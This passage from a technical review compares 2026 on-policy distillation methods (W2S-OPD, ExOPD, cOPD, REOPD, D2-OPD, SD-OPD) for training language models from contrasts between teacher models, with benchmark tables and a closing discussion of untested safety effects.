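| Ordinary OPD from the 4B model after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| SFT on that model's answers | 48.8 | 61.5 | 45.7 | 59.7 |

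Contrasting two small models of different sizes improved the student even though both were worse than it, and neither small model needed extra training. In mathematics, the student's accuracy rose by 11.1 points on one 30-problem competition but by only 1.4 on another. A wider size gap between the small models helped, since replacing the 0.6B model with a 1.7B one lowered the student's average mathematics score from 23.0 to 21.7.

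The training contrast was far more useful in mathematics, where the student outperformed the small model trained with reinforcement learning. The student also scored 5.3 points higher than it did with ordinary OPD from that model. In code, the student remained slightly worse than the small model. Each training step took only 20% longer with W2S-OPD than with ordinary OPD, because generating the student's answers took most of the time.

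The student is Qwen3 8B in "non-thinking" mode, a finished chat model with its long reasoning switched off, although Yu and colleagues call it a base model. Before distillation, it scored 26.1% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. When Fang, Wang and Pei used Qwen3 8B as a teacher, apparently with its reasoning on, it scored 75.0%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from restoring long reasoning that the student could already do.

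### Amplification and the tokens each contrast favours

Yu and colleagues varied α only for the training contrast. When α was small, the constructed teacher was almost identical to the starting student, and training on it worked worse than ordinary OPD. Results improved as α rose, then declined on most benchmarks. The main runs used 1.0 for mathematics and 0.75 for code. As α grows without limit, the teacher puts all its probability on the token with the highest log-ratio, which contrastive decoding's plausibility rule was designed to prevent.

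To see what each contrast rewards, Yu and colleagues took 200 of the student's mathematics solutions and found the 1% of tokens with the highest log-ratios. An automatic classifier assigned each token to a stage of problem-solving. The table shows the percentage of tokens in each of the main stages.

| Tokens | Analysis | Planning | Carrying out steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.2 | 8.6 | 40.7 | 3.8 |
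| Favoured by the training contrast | 40.5 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 2.9 |
| Favoured by the size contrast | 44.4 | 12.6 | 27.7 | 2.9 |
| Favoured by the hint contrast | 29.8 | 20.2 | 19.6 | 16.4 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the training and hint contrasts emphasise the framework of a solution, while the size contrast emphasises the solving itself. But the training and size contrasts differ only modestly. Both favour analysis and planning, and give tokens that carry out steps less weight than their share of all tokens would suggest.

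The hint contrast differs more clearly, because a sixth of its top tokens belong to the final answer. A model that has seen the correct answer can favour it without reasoning any better. This may be why the hint contrast helped the student so little, since the student was tested without hints.

### Size as a signal and as noise

Yu and colleagues' success with a size contrast seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who had argued five months earlier that the size part of a log-ratio is noise and should be removed. Their argument starts from the fact that ordinary OPD is already a form of reward maximisation. For any reference model,

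−KL(student ‖ teacher) = average of log(p_teacher / p_ref) − KL(student ‖ ref)

The average is over the student's answers. The reference model appears in both terms on the right and cancels, so its choice makes no difference. Yang and colleagues then multiply the reward, which is the first term on the right, by a factor λ. The ideal student becomes, up to a normalising constant,

log p_teacher + (λ − 1)(log p_teacher − log p_ref)

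When λ is above 1, the student learns to go past the teacher in the direction from the reference model to the teacher. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation, or ExOPD. They first tested it on a 4-billion-parameter student whose teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning. The teacher averaged 46.0 in mathematics. The student reached 46.5 with ordinary OPD and 48.0 with λ at 1.25. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's average only to 46.9.

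The choice of reference model matters once λ differs from 1. The correction uses the teacher's earlier version as the reference instead of the student's starting version, which removes the effect of model size from the added term.

However, Yang and colleagues correct only the extrapolation. With λ at 1.25, they remove the size difference from the extra quarter that they add to the teacher, but the target still includes the full teacher, with everything it gained from being larger.

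The two papers also make different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared extrapolation with and without the size part, in a setting where a pure training contrast was available. Yu and colleagues compared training on a size contrast with no training. A size contrast can be noisier than a training contrast and still improve on no training, which is consistent with Yu and colleagues' gains of 6.0 and 34.8 points in mathematics.

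The student's size relative to the pair also matters. In Yang and colleagues' case, the difference between the two models pushes the student towards a model larger than itself, which may know things the student lacks the capacity to learn. Yu and colleagues' student was larger than both models in the pair, so it could presumably represent what the 4B model had learned beyond the 0.6B one.

Other evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that uncorrected extrapolation from a 30-billion-parameter teacher raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average score from 42.6 to 45.3. They couldn't test the correction with that teacher because its earlier version was unavailable, so they tested it with a smaller teacher.

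Fang, Wang and Pei tested ExOPD on three teacher-student pairs. It beat ordinary OPD by 4.5 and 5.8 points on the two pairs where they could use an earlier version of the teacher as the reference. On the third pair, they had to use the student's starting version, and ExOPD scored 5.1 points lower than ordinary OPD. These results fit the argument for correction, although the models also differed between pairs.

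However, the size part was clearly not useless in an experiment with their own method, which limits how far the target may move from the teacher. They trained a 4-billion-parameter base model with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Extrapolating along the teacher's own training shift gave an average score of 44.3. Using the difference between the teacher and the starting student, which includes the size part, gave 45.1, and combining the two gave 47.2. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the first two are too close to rank.

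Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* that an uncorrected size contrast can go badly wrong. They applied W2S-OPD to Llama 3.2 3B, using Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters as the pair. The task was SQuAD 2.0, in which a model must answer questions about a passage, or decline if the passage doesn't contain the answer.

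The trained student began its answers with the wrong formatting, and its share of exactly correct answers fell from 54.2% to 3.4%. The 8B model gave the faulty opening token an average probability of 1.25%, but the constructed teacher gave it 71.1%. Presumably the 1B model gave it a much lower probability than the 8B model did, which made the ratio very large. The damage went beyond formatting, since accuracy was still only 34.7% when Hou and colleagues ignored the formatting error.

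With the same three models, W2S-OPD improved instruction following from 17.8% to 19.8%, so a pair that helps on one task can hurt performance on another. The contrast between model sizes therefore carries both a useful signal and differences unrelated to quality. A direct test would train the 8B student on the difference between the reinforcement-trained 4B model and the 0.6B model, then repeat the training with the 4B model's earlier version in place of the 0.6B model. Neither Yu et al. nor Yang et al. report this comparison.

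### Which tokens to trust

Using the same strength for every token gives the most extreme log-ratios the most influence. Yang and colleagues found that raising λ from 1.25 to 1.5 could make results worse, and they suspect that the student was exploiting tokens whose log-ratios were too large because of bias. Several later methods vary the influence of the difference from token to token.

The simplest rule, in *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*, allows a token's probability to rise only if at least one of the small models assigns it more than a minimum probability, but allows any token's probability to fall. It resembles the plausibility rule in contrastive decoding, which uses the large model's probabilities instead. When the small models were used to steer a larger one, the rule helped most with code, where steering without it had done worse than the small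 trained model alone.

Hou and colleagues' method, cOPD, leaves many tokens out of training altogether. It compares the student with a strong and a weak teacher and follows three rules:

- If the strong teacher gives a token more probability than the student does, and the weak teacher gives it less, training raises the token's probability.
- If the order is reversed, training lowers it.
- In all other cases, the method abstains.

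Both gaps must exceed 0.05. With probabilities of 0.6 for the strong teacher, 0.4 for the student and 0.2 for the weak teacher, the token qualifies for an increase. If the weak teacher's probability is 0.5 instead, the method ignores the token, although ordinary OPD would raise its probability.

Hou and colleagues first tested the idea without training. On 50 problems that the weak teacher had failed in all eight attempts, they let one of the teachers write four tokens whenever a token met the condition. More interventions by the strong teacher generally improved the student's accuracy, and more interventions by the weak teacher reduced it.

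They then trained a 1.7B Qwen3 student with the 4B model as the strong teacher and the 0.6B model as the weak one. The table shows the share of 173 competition problems that each student solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 53.2% |
| Best version of ordinary OPD | 56.1% |
| W2S-OPD | 57.8% |
| cOPD | 65.3% |

The cOPD student matched its 4B teacher. With a second set of models, which differed in training instead of size, cOPD solved 77.5% and the best ordinary OPD solved 75.1%, a difference of only four problems. Hou and colleagues trained on problems that the strong teacher could solve and the weak one couldn't, which favours a method based on the contrast. But cOPD still led slightly on the unfiltered data, 76.3% to 75.1%.

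Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, keep ordinary OPD at every token and adjust only the extrapolation. Their strength for a token is

λ = 1 + γq

where γ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the current batch of answers. The weight q is close to 1 when student and teacher agree about the token, and falls quickly as they diverge. At the paper's settings, a student probability of 0.5 and a teacher probability of 0.55 give a q of about 0.5. If the teacher's probability is 0.75, q is practically zero.

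When the student and teacher differ, REOPD still pulls the student towards the teacher, but not past it. So it isn't the opposite of cOPD, which acts only where they differ.

In mathematics, with a 4B student and a teacher made by training the same model with reinforcement learning, REOPD scored 47.66%, compared with 47.47% for a fixed λ of 1.25 and 46.28% for ordinary OPD. The advantage over the fixed value is about seven answers out of 3,840. The practical benefit of REOPD is that developers don't have to search for the best λ in each subject. In code, for example, the best fixed value was 1.5, and REOPD came within 0.15 points of the score it produced.

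Removing q lowered the mathematics score to 43.39%, below ordinary OPD. This drop overstates the value of judging individual tokens, because without q the strength could reach 2 at every token. Sun, Ma and colleagues also point out that q measures agreement, not correctness, so it can't detect when the student and teacher are both wrong.

Fang, Wang and Pei's D2-OPD sets the direction and distance of extrapolation separately. The direction combines the teacher's training shift with the difference between the teacher and the starting student, giving more weight to whichever is smaller at that position. A fixed limit ε caps the KL divergence between the target and the teacher. With ε at 1, the target can put all its probability on any token the teacher gives a probability of at least 0.37, but it can put no more than about a quarter on a group of tokens whose combined probability under the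 teacher is 0.001.

D2-OPD had the highest average score on three mathematics benchmarks with all three pairs of models. For the 4B base student with an 8B teacher, it scored 47.2, compared with 27.6 for ordinary OPD and 37.7 for the best competing method. It scored 43.3 without the limit ε and 34.2 without any extrapolation. The right limit depends on the models, since Fang, Wang and Pei used an ε of 4 for one of the three pairs.

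The teachers can also differ from the student in ways that have little to do with reasoning. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared a 1.7B student with a 4B teacher on mathematics answers. Their log-probabilities differed by an average of 1.23 at style tokens, such as connecting phrases and formatting, and 0.35 at mathematical tokens. OPD therefore makes larger corrections per token to the student's style than to its mathematics.

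The proposed method, SD-OPD, sets the size of each correction using the log-ratio between the student and its pre-trained version, and uses the teacher only to check the direction. If the teacher would move a token's probability the other way, the student doesn't train on that token. SD-OPD beat ordinary OPD by 7.8 to 10.4 points in mathematics across five pairs of models. It reduced the imbalance between style tokens and mathematical ones, but style tokens still had about three times as much weight.

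When Fang, Zhong and colleagues left out the teacher's check, the only reward was the student's difference from its pre-trained version, and training amplified that difference. The student's accuracy fell to zero on all six benchmarks, and its answers shrank to about six tokens. The same training contrast had been useful when the teacher checked it.

The main tests of cOPD, REOPD, D2-OPD and SD-OPD all used a teacher that was better than the student at the start, so it remains open whether their rules would also help when both models in the pair are weaker than the student. Waypoint-OPD, a relative of Direct-OPD, addresses that case. It uses an intermediate version of the small teacher to check whether the early and late parts of the teacher's training shifted probabilities in the same direction. In tests reported in *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer*, Waypoint-OPD averaged 42.3% on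 six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for Direct-OPD.

### Testing a pair before training

A developer can also check whether a pair is useful before training on it. The formula for the ideal student needs only the outputs of three frozen models, so the developer can generate answers from it without training and judge their quality. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* tests whether the quality of these answers predicts the result of training.

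The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, separately on mathematics, code and instruction following, and saved four versions from each run. For each version, they steered a 4-billion-parameter model with the difference between that version and the untrained 1.7B model, and also trained a student on the same difference with Direct-OPD. Scores from steering and training followed similar trends in all three subjects, and steering took a fraction of the compute. But steering did much worse than training with the earliest code version, so a developer who used steering as a quick test would have wrongly rejected that pair of models.

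The scores alone were also not enough to choose a teacher. In instruction following, later versions of the small model scored higher on an automatic benchmark but had begun to write very short, repetitive answers, so the researchers used an earlier version. The change had raised the scores, but users would probably dislike it, and the student would have learned it through the log-ratio.

The steered answers can also serve as training data. The researchers kept those that passed an automatic check and trained the student on them with SFT. This averaged 47.1% across mathematics, code and instruction following, compared with 44.7% for a version of Direct-OPD, and took 14.8 GPU-hours instead of 108.4. The comparison isn't fully even, because the new method discards wrong answers, while Direct-OPD trains on the student's answers, right or wrong.

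A comparison with stronger teachers avoids this problem because it applies the same check to every source. The 4B student reached 36.1% in mathematics after training on 2,623 correct answers from the steered model, but 33.1% after training on 3,467 correct answers from the stronger Qwen3 14B. The steered answers were probably closer to what the student would have written itself. The same small pair also worked for a 14B student, which scored 41.6%, compared with 32.6% after training on its own correct answers.

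### Correct answers and human preferences

These studies mostly tested student models on mathematics and code, where software can check the answers. None of the main experiments in the seven papers measured which answers people preferred or how student models respond to harmful requests. Fang, Wang and Pei state that distillation can transfer biased or harmful behaviour from the teacher and that their evaluations don't test for this.

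Yu and colleagues also tested their student outside mathematics and code. Training on the mathematics contrast raised its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 38.9% to 56.5%. On IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the score rose only from 26.3% to 27.0%, while ordinary OPD lowered it to 25.9%.

Hou and colleagues' use of SQuAD 2.0 is the closest any of the papers comes to a safety test, because a model that declines to answer when it lacks the information avoids inventing an answer. With the Llama models, cOPD raised the rate of correct refusals from 46.2% to 73.0%, while W2S-OPD lowered it to 13.3%, even with formatting errors ignored. Measuring accuracy only on questions that have answers would have missed this drop.

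The strongest results in this work came from contrasts produced by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The developers had already chosen what the difference between the small models should reward, and distillation trained the student toward the same thing. The same procedure could presumably transfer a preference for helpful or harmless answers if the small model had learned one, as earlier experiments with DPO-trained pairs suggest. When the contrast comes from model size, nobody chooses what the difference rewards, and a six-point improvement in mathematics is weak evidence about how the student's tone, honesty or refusals will change.
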